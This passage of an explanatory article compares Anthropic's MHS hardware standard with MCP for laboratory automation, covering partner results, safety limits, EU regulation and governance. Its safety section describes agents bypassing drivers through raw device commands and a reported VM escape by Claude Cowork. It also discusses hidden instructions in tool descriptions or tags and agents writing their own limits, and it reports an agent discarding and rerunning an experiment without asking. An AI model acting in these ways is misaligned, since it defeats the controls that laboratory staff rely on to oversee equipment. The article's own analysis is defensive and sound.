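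noze reports that writing drivers for these incompatible machines, on three computers, and the software to coordinate them took about eight hours, compared with the several weeks that a vendor usually needs for such a set-up. The comparison is loose, because a vendor's weeks may include installation, testing and training, and the laboratory will have to maintain its own drivers.

The researchers then induced six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, a device that did not respond and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. This is a useful check of the set-up, but six cases are too few to estimate how often the system would miss a fault.

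In the first dose-response run, the highest concentration was 200 micrograms per millilitre. The signal saturated, meaning that it stopped rising although the concentration kept increasing. The agent judged the run by R², a measure of how well a curve fits the data:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the curve) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

The score is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a curve that predicts no better than the average. The first run scored below 0.9. The agent discarded the plate, repeated the experiment on a fresh one with a maximum of 100 micrograms per millilitre, and accepted the new result without asking anybody. noze does not report the second score.

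Repeating an experiment until the curve fits is risky because a poor fit can also mean that the substance behaves unexpectedly. Here the saturation gave the agent a physical reason to repeat the run, and halving the top concentration was a sensible response. A laboratory that lets an agent make this decision would still want to set the threshold beforehand and keep the data from discarded plates.

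Anthropic says the experiments ran about three times faster than before. It does not break down the time saved, so some of it may come from the robot arm replacing a person who carried plates, which would have saved time with any control software.

### Genentech's bubbles

Genentech tested MHS on the BCA assay, which measures the total protein in a sample. Chemicals turn the sample purple, and a plate reader measures how strong the colour is. The result depends on accurate pipetting, because a sample with too little liquid will seem to contain too little protein.

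Claude's task was to find the best pipetting speed for water and for a solution of bovine serum albumin, a common test protein. It compared each of its transfers with an expert's transfer on the same plate and adjusted the speed to reduce the difference. noze gives the results:

| Liquid | Speed Claude chose | Time to transfer 100 microlitres | Typical error against the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
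| Water | 140 microlitres per second | 0.7 seconds | 0.016 |
| Protein solution | 10 microlitres per second | 10 seconds | 0.181 |

The errors are root-mean-square values, which give large differences extra weight. Claude's error relative to the expert was about eleven times as large for the protein solution, the liquid the assay is about, as for water. Genentech's automation experts considered both speeds reasonable for their equipment. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect liquid.

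Bubbles change how much liquid the pipette draws up, interfere with the sensor that detects the liquid's surface and distort the colour reading. When a bubble caused an error, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, but each attempt stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Buntz also reports that Claude's first response produced more foam.

A failed attempt to pipette can change the sample, whereas a failed software command usually leaves the program as it was, so retrying with new settings often works. A person had to tell Claude that bubbles were causing the problem and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson was added to reusable instructions for handling liquids.

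The same instructions would help an agent that works through MCP.

### The University of Washington and Tetsuwan Scientific

Zihao Song, a PhD student at the University of Washington, connected six instruments in less than a week, including writing the drivers, according to noze. Song built a dashboard for monitoring the instruments remotely and had a robot arm and a liquid handler pass plates to each other without colliding.

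Song's agent supervised qPCR, which copies DNA through repeated heating and cooling while an instrument measures the amount of DNA. Each cycle can at most double the DNA, so ten extra cycles could multiply it by up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The agent used the measurements to decide when to stop. A conventional program could do this too if somebody had defined the stopping point. Anthropic gives no figures for how well the agent chose it.

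Tetsuwan Scientific used MHS in a qPCR project on pollution in San Pedro Creek in California. A camera detected bubbles in a tube that a robot arm was holding. The system looked for other devices on the network and messaged people on Slack to propose moving the tube to a centrifuge and spinning it gently. This was a better response than Claude's repeated attempts at Genentech, partly because a camera had identified the bubbles.

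Tetsuwan also measured 9,143 dispenses of four liquids to improve the software that plans its pipetting. According to noze, the software's predictions of precision were about 12% more accurate than the manufacturer's specification and came closer in 31 of 45 runs, with a p-value of about 0.001. A simple sign test gives a p-value of about 0.008, which is the chance of coming closer in at least 31 of 45 runs if both methods are equally good. The lower figure would make sense if three or four of the other runs were ties, which a sign test leaves out. The improvement is probably real either way, but it concerns Tetsuwan's planning software more than MHS.

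### No project compared MHS with plain MCP

None of the six projects reports testing MHS against MCP servers for the same devices. QuEra compared its new script with an old script and with experts, and Carnegie Mellon compared its set-up time with a vendor's. These comparisons show that the combination of MHS, Claude and the laboratory's experts worked well, but not how much MHS contributed.

Claude may account for much of the speed. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what the company's models can do, plugged a laptop running Claude Code into a robot dog and gave Claude Opus 4.7 tasks that two human teams had already attempted. A researcher entered the first instruction and approved commands. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, Opus 4.7 was on average more than 18 times faster than the team that had used Claude and more than 37 times faster than the team that had not.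 A capable model with a general programming harness can therefore save a lot of time on unfamiliar hardware. That could also explain Carnegie Mellon's eight hours, if Claude wrote most of the drivers.

Other groups are also using models on quantum hardware. OpenAI describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on calibrating qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), a task in which each measurement determines the next step, as in QuEra's tuning. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* describes a control system from QLab and Duke University that lets an agent write its own code for trapped-ion experiments while protecting the equipment from damage.

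MCP can also connect AI to quantum computers. In *An AI Ran Its Own Quantum Experiment on Real Hardware*, Claude had three MCP tools, one each for a simulator, a 9-qubit processor at the Dutch institute QuTech and IBM's 133-qubit Torino processor. Claude designed circuits, submitted them, analysed the errors and tried again. The tools let it submit complete jobs to machines that other people's software kept in working order. QuEra's agent, by contrast, was working on that kind of software and needed access to individual filters and feedback settings.

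An MCP server could also have offered those settings. The 363 experiments reported by noze took 16 hours, or about 2.6 minutes each, so a few extra milliseconds for an MCP message would not have been noticeable. The finished script runs without a model and could probably send the same commands through the manufacturers' own software. MHS may have made the instruments quicker to connect, and limits in the drivers may have made the team more willing to leave the agent alone overnight, but QuEra did not measure either effect.

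The experts' contribution is clearer, though nobody reports how many hours they spent. Ostroumov redirected the agent at QuEra, and Genentech's staff explained the bubbles and judged whether the pipetting speeds were reasonable. A laboratory without such experts might connect its devices just as quickly but get worse results.

To find out what MHS adds, researchers could give the same devices and the same model to several teams and assign each team at random to MHS or to MCP servers. Random assignment matters because a team that built both versions would be faster the second time. Half of the teams in each group would also receive the same written notes about the equipment, since notes are part of MHS but could be added to MCP. Suppose the average set-up times were as follows:

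| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | 20 hours | 14 hours |
| MHS | 16 hours | 10 hours |

In this invented result, the notes save six hours with either standard, and MHS saves another four. If MCP with notes also took ten hours, MHS would save no set-up time for a laboratory that had good notes. The researchers would have to record every hour of expert help. They could also repeat the test with another company's model to see how much the results depend on Claude.

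Set-up time would be a better measure than the success rate of the finished scripts. If one script succeeded 99.3% of the time and another 98.3%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,900 trials of each, far more than QuEra's 700. The test should also include adding another device later and running an experiment in which devices exchange data quickly, as on Janelia's microscopes, because MHS has its clearest technical advantage in fast data exchange.

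Carnegie Mellon's equipment would suit a first version of this comparison. The team plans to publish its drivers, so another laboratory with the same three machines could time how long setup takes with those drivers and with newly written MCP servers. It could then repeat the six faults on both setups.

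## Where do the safety limits sit in each standard?

A check like the ones that stopped Carnegie Mellon's six faults can run in the AI application, the MCP server, the driver or the device itself. The application can ask a person before it sends a command, and the other three can reject the command. MCP's safeguards cover the application and the server, while MHS puts its limits in the driver.

### What MCP requires and what it only advises

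In MCP's specification, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may ignore for a good reason, and OPTIONAL marks something the developer may include or leave out. The words have these formal meanings only when capitalized.

The Model Context Protocol overview states that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lowercase, and only capitalized keywords mark formal requirements. The protocol's detailed page on tools says only that a person SHOULD always be able to refuse a call, which is a recommendation. An application that runs tools without asking therefore goes against the overview but breaks no formal requirement.

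| Safeguard | Status | Who has to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Let a person refuse a tool call | Advice | The AI application |
| Show the inputs to the user before the call | Advice | The AI application |
| Keep a log of tool calls | Advice | The AI application |
| Check all inputs | Requirement | The server |
| Control who has access | Requirement | The server |
| Use MCP's own authorization system | Optional | The server and the AI application |
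| Label tools as read-only or destructive | Optional | The server |

Even MCP's requirements depend on developers choosing to follow them. The overview says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Maxim Zavodchik, who directs threat research at the internet company Akamai, told SecurityWeek that after the July 2026 revision the critical security boundaries are "entirely dependent on how developers implement them".

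Authorization determines what a particular user's client may do. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client of a remote server obtains an access token and sends it with every request. The token carries permissions called scopes. A laboratory could define one scope for reading a heater's temperature and another for changing it. The server must check that the token is valid and was meant for that server. If the token lacks a scope that a request needs, the server should name that scope so the client can ask for it. A local server should instead get its credentials from the computer it runs on.

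Scopes normally control who may use a tool, but a server may also base the required scope on the inputs. For example, it could require a special permission for inputs above 80 °C. The server's developer would have to write that rule.

The labels, which MCP calls annotations, indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes could be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. If a label is missing, the application should assume the riskier answer, but a March 2026 post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project notes that applications differ in how strictly they follow these defaults.

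An MCP server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the design of the labels how an application could use information it can't trust. The eventual compromise was to call every label a hint and let each application decide how much weight to give it. A company that runs its own servers might skip confirmation for reading a temperature but require it for changing one. Because the labels "aren't enforcement," the post recommends network controls or sandboxing for guarantees. Sandboxing confines a program to the files and connections it needs.

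### Limits that the device declares

According to MBF Bioscience, MHS devices declare bounds, interlocks and emergency stops "in the standard itself". On a centrifuge, for example, a bound might cap the speed at 15,000 revolutions per minute, an interlock could keep the rotor still until the lid is closed, and an emergency stop would halt the rotor no matter what else the machine was doing.

QuEra wrote that MHS enforces these protections at the hardware interface, "independent of the model". The check is ordinary code that compares a requested value with a stored one, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model has misread the task, been deceived by a document or come from another company.

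QuEra's laser tuning is the best published evidence that an agent can do a lot of work within limits that people set beforehand. None of Claude's roughly 12,500 evaluations made the laser jump to another mode. However, QuEra does not separate the limits in the MHS drivers from the protections in its own tuning software, so the result cannot be credited to MHS alone.

MBF Bioscience says agents work within the declared limits "by default", which could mean that an authorised person can override them. Neither company explains in its published descriptions who that person would be, or whether a driver without any limits would still count as an MHS driver.

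### How ScanImage would protect a microscope

MBF Bioscience's plans for ScanImage give the most detailed picture of these protections.

ScanImage will validate a complete configuration before it arms an acquisition (makes the microscope ready to record), because checking each setting separately would miss conflicts between them. Suppose a microscope can scan at most 16,000 lines a second, and an agent asks for 1,024 lines per image at 30 images a second. The microscope might allow either value in another configuration, but together they require 30,720 lines a second. With 512 lines per image, the total is 15,360, which is within the limit. If the program finds the conflict before the recording starts, the researcher doesn't lose a session with a live animal.

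Once a recording is running, an agent can change only a deliberately short list of settings, which MBF Bioscience has not published. A short list makes sense because every change during a run could undo the earlier validation, and the program has much less time to check the new combination. However, an agent with a good reason to change another setting has to stop the recording and start again.

The Model Hardware Standard's emergency stop will reach the hardware without waiting behind other commands. If it had to wait behind twenty commands that each took half a second, it would take effect after ten seconds, and a laser could damage tissue in that time. A model may still need several seconds to notice a problem and trigger the stop, so an ordinary program that watches the instrument could trigger it sooner. MCP has no equivalent, since a server that receives a request to cancel a long job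 only has to acknowledge it.

Finally, the MHS interface won't operate until somebody has properly commissioned ScanImage, which normally means setting it up and checking it on the particular microscope. This works like an interlock on the whole instrument, so an agent that finds a half-configured microscope on the network can't use it.

### A request for 120 °C

Suppose a heating block holds closed tubes of watery samples. The samples would boil at about 100 °C and could force the lids open, so the laboratory has set a limit of 95 °C. An agent misreads a procedure and requests 120 °C.

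An MCP server can refuse this request. Its author could describe the permitted input like this:

```json
"celsius": {
  "type": "number",
  "maximum": 95
}
```

The server compares 120 with the maximum and returns an error such as "120 °C is above the limit of 95 °C", which the model can use to correct its request.

However, the author has to write the `maximum` line and the check that enforces it. Without that line, 120 is a valid number, and a server could meet MCP's requirement to check all inputs and still pass the command to the heater, because MCP doesn't supply the temperature to check against.

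MCP's other safeguards might not catch the mistake either. A scope that lets an agent change the temperature would normally allow both 37 °C and 120 °C. A "destructive" label applies to the whole tool, so the application would show the same warning for both. A person who sees 120 could refuse the call, but only if they know the limit and are still reading the requests carefully.

With MHS, the limit belongs in the heater's driver. The agent can see the limit in the reference file, and if it still requests 120, the driver rejects the request. The table compares a request sent through an MCP server with a script that calls the driver directly.

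| Where somebody has written the limit | Request through MCP | Script that uses the driver directly |
|---|---|---|
| In the MCP server's code | Server refuses | Command goes through |
| In the MHS driver | Driver refuses | Driver refuses |
| Only in a tool description or a tag | Depends on the model | Depends on whoever wrote the script |
| Nowhere | Command goes through | Command goes through |

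The last row is the same for both standards, because MHS also depends on an author to write the limit. But MHS has a designated place for it, so a technician who reads the reference file and finds no maximum temperature can see that something is missing. With MCP, the technician might have to read the server's code to find that out.

The heater may have its own protection, such as a fuse that cuts the power when the block gets too hot. Neither standard replaces this protection, and a laboratory should want it because it works even when the driver has crashed.

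### When a limit is missing or wrong

A unit error can defeat a driver's limit. If a heater's maximum is 95 °C but somebody enters it in Fahrenheit, as 203, a driver that works in Celsius will accept a request for 120 °C and report success. A laboratory could catch this by testing the driver on a simulated heater, where a request for 96 °C should fail.

A limit that protects the equipment may not protect the sample. The manufacturer knows what temperature the heating block can withstand, but many proteins lose their shape well below 95 °C, so the laboratory would need a lower limit for those samples. Anthropic has not said whether users can add their own enforced limits or only describe them in tags.

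Whoever writes the driver also sets its safety limits. The University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon teams wrote their own drivers, and laboratories will probably leave much of this work to AI agents. A model could then set the limits that are supposed to restrain it. Someone who knows the equipment should review those limits, and the laboratory should store the driver where the agent can't edit it.

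An agent might also bypass the driver. The heater still accepts its manufacturer's own commands, so an agent with full access to the connected computer could send one directly. The Next Web has reported that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for desktop computers, could escape the virtual machine meant to isolate it and read login credentials on a Mac. The limits are independent of the model only while the driver is the model's only route to the device. To prevent this kind of bypass, a laboratory could run the drivers on a separate computer that accepts only MHS commands.

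Descriptions are another weak point in both standards. Language models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from instructions hidden in text they read, such as an MCP tool description or an MHS tag. A driver's enforced limits help here, because a misleading tag might persuade the agent to request 120 °C, but the driver would still reject the request. This holds only if editing a tag can't change the enforced limit. Anthropic writes that the driver uses the tags to produce a file that includes the safety limits, but how the tags relate to the enforced limits is unclear. Until Anthropic publishes the details, laboratories have good reason to restrict who can edit tags and to use drivers only from sources they trust.

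### Permitted commands that do harm together

A robot arm may be allowed to reach over a sample plate, and a liquid handler may be allowed to lower its needle into the same plate. If both do so at once, they collide, although neither has exceeded a limit. Permitted actions can also cause problems when they continue for a long time or are repeated. A heater held at a permitted 90 °C all night may dry out an open sample. At Genentech, each of Claude's retries was an ordinary pipetting step, but together they made more foam.

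MCP's maintainers describe the same problem in software. They argue that the risk of a tool that searches email depends on which other tools the agent has. An agent with one tool that can read private data and another that can send messages to outsiders could leak the data.

Interlocks that cover more than one device can prevent some of these accidents. For example, the arm's driver could refuse to move until the liquid handler reports that its needle is up. But somebody has to foresee each of the many dangerous combinations. Six devices with five possible states each have 5⁶ = 15,625 combined states, most of them harmless, which is too many for anyone to check one by one.

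A laboratory can reduce the problem by checking the complete plan before anything moves. ScanImage will do this for one microscope's configuration. A simulation could do it for a script that uses several machines, provided it includes everything the arm could hit, such as the shelf above it.

Human approval works better for complete plans too. The colour-mixing workflow in NIMO Controller had 144 commands, 12 for each of 12 mixtures. Approving each one in five seconds would take 12 minutes, and a person would probably have stopped reading by the hundredth. They could use those 12 minutes to study the whole workflow instead. The laboratory could reserve separate approvals for irreversible steps, such as using up the last of a sample. Anthropic says that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still requires expert oversight, so the person approving the plan needs to know the equipment.

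### What a limit cannot know about an experiment

Even perfect device limits would not reduce the risk of someone using a pipetting robot to make a poison. The robot's driver can check the volume and speed of a transfer, but the robot moves 100 microlitres in the same way whether the experiment is meant to produce a medicine or a poison.

The model may recognise and refuse a dangerous request, and a laboratory can require a person to approve each new experiment. Anthropic is also developing what it calls a physical safety roadmap to strengthen its rules against misuse and how it enforces them. During the research preview, it will build more safety evaluations with its partners. It intends to include findings from the preview in the safety guidance it publishes when it makes MHS open source.

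These plans are sensible, but Anthropic has not explained what the evaluations will measure. A useful evaluation would include harmful sequences made entirely of permitted commands, because testing only an over-limit request, such as 120 °C, would mostly confirm that the driver checks temperatures against its limit.

Anthropic can enforce its policies by blocking a customer who misuses Claude, but it can't block somebody who uses an open-source MHS driver with another company's model, or with a script and no model. For those users, control has to come from the other model's developer, the laboratory or the law.

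### Could an MHS file be a regulated safety component in Europe?

The Next Web argues that a specification limiting a robot arm's speed and angles performs a safety function. By this argument, anyone who writes an MHS file for the European market may have written a safety component regulated under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023).

The regulation does include software in its definition of a safety component. But the software must meet several conditions:

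- Its purpose is to fulfil a safety function, which means reducing a risk.
- A supplier places it on the market independently of the machine.
- Its failure would endanger people.
- The machine can function without it, or with an ordinary component in its place.

A reference file that only describes an arm's limits is unlikely to qualify, since it enforces nothing, but a driver is more likely to. If a company sells an MHS driver for another manufacturer's robot arm and advertises that it keeps the arm slow enough to work beside people, that driver could meet all four conditions. It could still meet them if the company gave it away, because the regulation covers free products that a business supplies as part of its commercial activity.

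Other MHS drivers look much less likely to count. If the arm's manufacturer builds the driver into the arm, nobody places it on the market separately, although the arm as a whole must still comply. A laboratory that writes a driver for its own use doesn't place it on the market either. The heating block's limit protects samples more than people, and a block without moving parts isn't machinery under the regulation.

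The regulation also excludes machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. This exclusion could cover an experimental rig that a research group builds for one project, but it would be harder to apply to a standard robot arm used in a laboratory.

The definition of "substantial modification" also matters for a laboratory that adds MHS to an arm it already owns. The term includes digital changes that the manufacturer did not plan for, if they create a new hazard or increase an existing one and the machine then needs new guards or certain other protective measures. Letting an agent move an arm that previously repeated one fixed path might qualify.

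A safety component would not automatically need inspection by an outside body. According to a UK government memorandum in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), only products listed in the regulation's Annex I can need one. Outside assessment is compulsory for products in Part A of that list. Manufacturers of products in Part B can assess their own work if they follow a suitable harmonised standard (an officially recognised technical standard). The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning in the compulsory group. A driver that compares 120 with 95 does not evolve, but it might still fall under Part B, which includes logic units for safety functions.

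The EU's Machinery Regulation will still apply from 20 January 2027, the date The Next Web gives. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, confirmed the date in August 2026, after the EU had changed its AI rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them, so the regulation will apply for some time before its detailed AI requirements do.

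Putting the limits in a driver could make compliance easier for manufacturers. According to the UK memorandum, AI that only automates a task does not perform a safety function. If a fixed driver keeps a robot arm within safe limits, the manufacturer can argue that the agent only automates the work. But AI can count as a safety component when its failure could endanger people, so the argument would depend on whether the driver can keep the arm safe when the agent makes a mistake.

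## How open is each standard, and who controls it?

Anthropic released MCP as an open standard and intends to make MHS open source. "Open" can mean at least four things here, and a standard can be open in some of these senses but not others.

| Meaning of "open" | What it gives a laboratory | MCP | MHS in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with any model | It can replace Claude with another company's model | Yes. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all support it | Anthropic says so, but its announcement names only Claude |
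| Published specification | Its programmer can write a connection without asking permission | Yes | No |
| Open-source code | It can use and change software that others have written | Yes | No, though Anthropic has promised it |
| More than one company in charge | No single company can change the rules alone | Partly | No sign of it |

### How competitors came to use MCP

Developers could use MCP from the day Anthropic announced it, but few did at first. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025, updated November 2026) lists 13,822 downloads of the TypeScript development kit in November 2024, 4.2 million in April 2025, and 20.9 million in May 2025.

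OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, had adopted MCP in between. On 26 March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "people love MCP and we are excited to add support across our products". *MCP vs A2A in 2026* treats that post as close to the end of the contest between protocols. Google confirmed support in Gemini in April. The fivefold jump in May fits that reading, but Microsoft's Visual Studio Code also announced support that month, so the jump can't be credited to OpenAI alone.

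In GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*, Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer who works on MCP, partly explained why OpenAI supports a rival's standard. He said the AI platforms had each tried their own plug-in systems, but these "just didn't get much traction". A plug-in for one company's product reached only that product's users, so few developers built one. By adopting MCP, OpenAI could offer its customers servers that developers had already written for Claude.

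### Who decides what goes into MCP

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded the organization, whose top tier of members also includes Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but the MCP project said at the time that it keeps "full autonomy" over the protocol's technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025), so joining did not give these companies control of it.

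Anyone may propose a change to MCP by submitting a Specification Enhancement Proposal, under a process that the Model Context Protocol (2025) project introduced that July. A laboratory that wanted to add an emergency stop, which MCP currently lacks, would post its proposal on GitHub and look for a project maintainer to sponsor it. The Core Maintainers, who steer the specification, meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals.

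The Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. The Model Context Protocol governance page compares the role to a "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a common open-source term for a founder who has the final say. It also says that Lead Maintainers are expected to explain their reasoning in public.

MCP's two Lead Maintainers are David Soria Parra of Anthropic, who co-created the protocol, and Den Delimarsky, who joined Soria Parra in the role in April 2026. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement lists Delimarsky as an Anthropic employee too. So people from Anthropic still had the final say over MCP four months after the company gave it away. As far as *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) shows, this was still the case in August 2026, eight months after the handover.

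GitHub says the move to the Linux Foundation supports equal rights to contribute. That seems right, but an equal right to propose changes doesn't imply an equal right to approve them. Cooper described the working relationships as personal: "I don't meet with Anthropic, I meet with David." This probably helps engineers from rival companies cooperate, but it also means the balance between companies can shift when somebody changes jobs. Delimarsky was at Microsoft when GitHub published its article.

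Anthropic's power over MCP has limits. The Core Maintainers include people from other companies, such as Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services, who joined the group in April. The project must now wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. And because the code and specification are public, OpenAI or Google could copy them and develop their own version if Anthropic's people began to favour Claude. Other companies would be reluctant to do this because it would split the supply of servers that makes MCP useful, but the Lead Maintainers have the same reason not to provoke it.

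### MCP's growth since the transfer

When Anthropic transferred MCP, it reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript development kits. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports about 656 million in the 30 days to mid-November 2026, nearly seven times as many. The official registry, a public list of MCP servers, had 64,935 entries on 15 November, up from almost 2,000 a year earlier. Developers added 16,264 of them in October.

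The 64,935 figure is the number of listings in the registry, some of which may have no users. It isn't comparable to the "more than 10,000" that Anthropic reported in December 2025, which was a count of active public servers wherever Anthropic found them.

Download counts also don't show how many people use the kits, because automated systems that build and test software often fetch a fresh copy each time they run. Monthly downloads of the Python kit fell by 30% between August and September 2026, from 330 million to 230 million, while the TypeScript kit's rose and new registry listings nearly doubled. A change in a few large automated systems is a more likely cause of the drop than almost a third of Python developers giving up MCP that month.

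Still, all of these measures point to rapid growth over the year.

### What Anthropic has released of MHS

Only participants in the research preview have official access to MHS. Laboratories, manufacturers and others can apply through a waitlist, and Anthropic chooses whom to admit. Anthropic's announcement page still described a preview on 20 November 2026. In early December, MHS still had no public specification, official code or licence.

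The missing licence matters even to a company willing to wait for the code, because a licence determines whether a manufacturer may put MHS software into a product it sells and whether it must publish its own changes. Some open-source licences require publishing changes and others don't, so Tecan and Universal Robots can't tell from the term "open source" alone what they may keep private.

Anthropic has not named a governing body for MHS or said it will create one. Neither Anthropic nor Janelia has said whether Janelia, which helped develop MHS, has a formal vote on the design. A laboratory that wanted a change to MHS could only ask Anthropic.

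Open-sourcing MHS, as promised, would make its code available under an open licence, and almost certainly its specification too, but it would not determine who controls the standard. MCP was open source for just over a year before Anthropic transferred it. Anthropic could do the same with MHS but has not committed to doing so.

### How far the vendors have got

Anthropic named ten companies that are working on MHS support and chose its wording for each carefully. Counting the names alone would exaggerate how much equipment works with MHS.

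| Stage in August 2026 | Company | Work on MHS |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Danaher | Considering uses in its smart instruments and autonomous laboratories |
| Experimenting | QIAGEN | A working proof of concept on QIAsymphony Connect, a machine that purifies DNA and RNA |
| Testing | Doosan Robotics | Robot arms that check product quality or work together |
| Planning | Universal Robots | Has had early access and plans to support MHS on its robotics platform |
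| Building | Automata | Support in LINQ, its laboratory automation platform, to handle instrument errors |
| Building | MBF Bioscience | A driver for the ScanImage microscope software |
| Building | Tecan | Support in its Fluent pipetting robots |
| Building | Hugging Face | Support in LeRobot, its robotics library |
| Building | Raspberry Pi | Support in several products, after successful tests of a camera driver |
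| Private pre-release | Amazon Web Services | A version of Strands Robots for preview participants |
| General release | None | |

Danaher's entry contains no commitments. QIAGEN has working software, but its aim so far is to show how an agent could help a laboratory diagnose a fault and save the samples. Amazon Web Services is the closest to shipping, but its package is only for participants.

Hugging Face presumably has to keep any work on MHS support for LeRobot private until Anthropic publishes the standard. LeRobot is open source, so if the public version included that support, anyone could read the code and work out at least part of MHS. Nvidia, which has its own ambitions in robotics, was set to buy Hugging Face for $13 billion when Forlini reported on MHS in August, and the acquisition could also change Hugging Face's plans.

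### Why a company might give a standard away

Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Forlini that the company wants to spare scientists from vendor lock-in, in which a customer stays with a bad supplier because switching costs too much. A laboratory can be locked in to an equipment manufacturer, whose instruments work only with its own software, or to an AI company. MHS drivers could reduce lock-in to manufacturers. The promise that any model can use MHS addresses lock-in to AI companies, including Anthropic.

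Anthropic also has a commercial interest in MHS, though it has not given this as a reason and this is an inference from how it earns money. Anthropic sells access to Claude, so anything that makes Claude useful in more places can increase sales, even if Anthropic earns nothing from the standard.

As an invented example, suppose an agent would save a laboratory $40,000 a year and the model would cost $10,000. If connecting the instruments costs $50,000, the laboratory loses $20,000 in the first year and may not try. If a free standard reduces that cost to $5,000, the laboratory gains $25,000 in the first year, and some AI company gains a $10,000 customer.

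That customer might choose OpenAI. But if a closed standard attracted 100 laboratories and an open one attracted 1,000, each spending $10,000, Anthropic would earn more from a quarter of the larger group ($2.5 million) than from all of the smaller one ($1 million).

MCP's growth suggests that the larger group is realistic. Anthropic reported that Claude's directory of MCP connectors grew from over 75 in December 2025 to over 950 in July 2026. When Google backed the foundation, Richard Seroter of Google Cloud argued more generally that "for new technology to get widely adopted, we need shared standards."

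Cool's aim and the commercial one are compatible, since scientists could gain from open drivers while Anthropic gains from selling them a model. But the two aims could conflict during the preview. A laboratory that starts with Claude will write its tags, scripts and instructions while watching how Claude uses them, and may later find that another model needs different ones. The laboratory could still switch, but it would have to test its experiments again. The longer outsiders wait for MHS, the more laboratories could be in this position.

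### What the closed preview costs

Anthropic says it is running the preview to work on safety before a general release. This is a serious reason, because withdrawing faulty software doesn't undo a collision it has caused. noze makes the related point that software isolation cannot contain an error that moves a robot arm.

Anthropic also says the standard itself needs more work, and changing it is easier during a private trial. MCP's July 2026 revision forced developers to rewrite servers that relied on sessions. A similar change to MHS after release could affect drivers inside instruments that a laboratory keeps for ten years and rarely updates.

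However, outsiders can't look for mistakes in the MHS specification because they can't read it. The official MCP repositories published 87 security advisories between 1 January and 15 November 2026, 39 of them rated high or critical. That is a worrying number of flaws, but users can read about them and install the corrections. MHS may have fewer flaws or more, but only people in the preview can find out.

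Safety is also a better reason to restrict the software than to withhold the specification. Anthropic could publish the specification as a draft and keep its own drivers within the preview. Manufacturers could then comment on the draft, and security researchers could look for ways around the limits. The best objection is that people would immediately build drivers from the draft and connect them to real machines without proper limits. They probably would, but developers outside the preview are already building their own versions from the announcement, with less information about how the limits should work.

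A preview of some months seems reasonable. But Anthropic has not given an end date or said what conditions would end it, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the delay is careful or indefinite.

### Why hardware may take longer

MCP spread quickly partly because a few companies could bring it to a very large audience. Once ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot supported it, a developer's server could reach the users of all three. Laboratory equipment, by contrast, comes from many suppliers, and a single rig can combine products from several.

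Instrument standards also have fewer volunteers than MCP. GitHub reported that MCP's code collected 37,000 stars, which are the site's bookmarks, in under eight months. noze found that the repositories for SiLA 2, a lab instrument standard, had between ten and twenty. noze notes that stars are a poor measure of quality and that few people build instruments. But that also leaves fewer people who might write a missing driver in their spare time.

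Older equipment would also slow the adoption of MHS. If laboratories replaced a tenth of their instruments every year, and every new instrument supported MHS from tomorrow, only about a fifth of all instruments would support it after two years. A laboratory with six instruments would have about one that did, on average. Manufacturers can speed this up by updating older models, and laboratories can write their own drivers. In Europe, manufacturers of robot arms may also have to check whether a driver counts as a safety component before they sell it.

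MHS might spread first among hobbyists and robotics students. They can install new software on a Raspberry Pi without asking a manufacturer, and a mistake with a small camera costs much less than one with a two-photon microscope.
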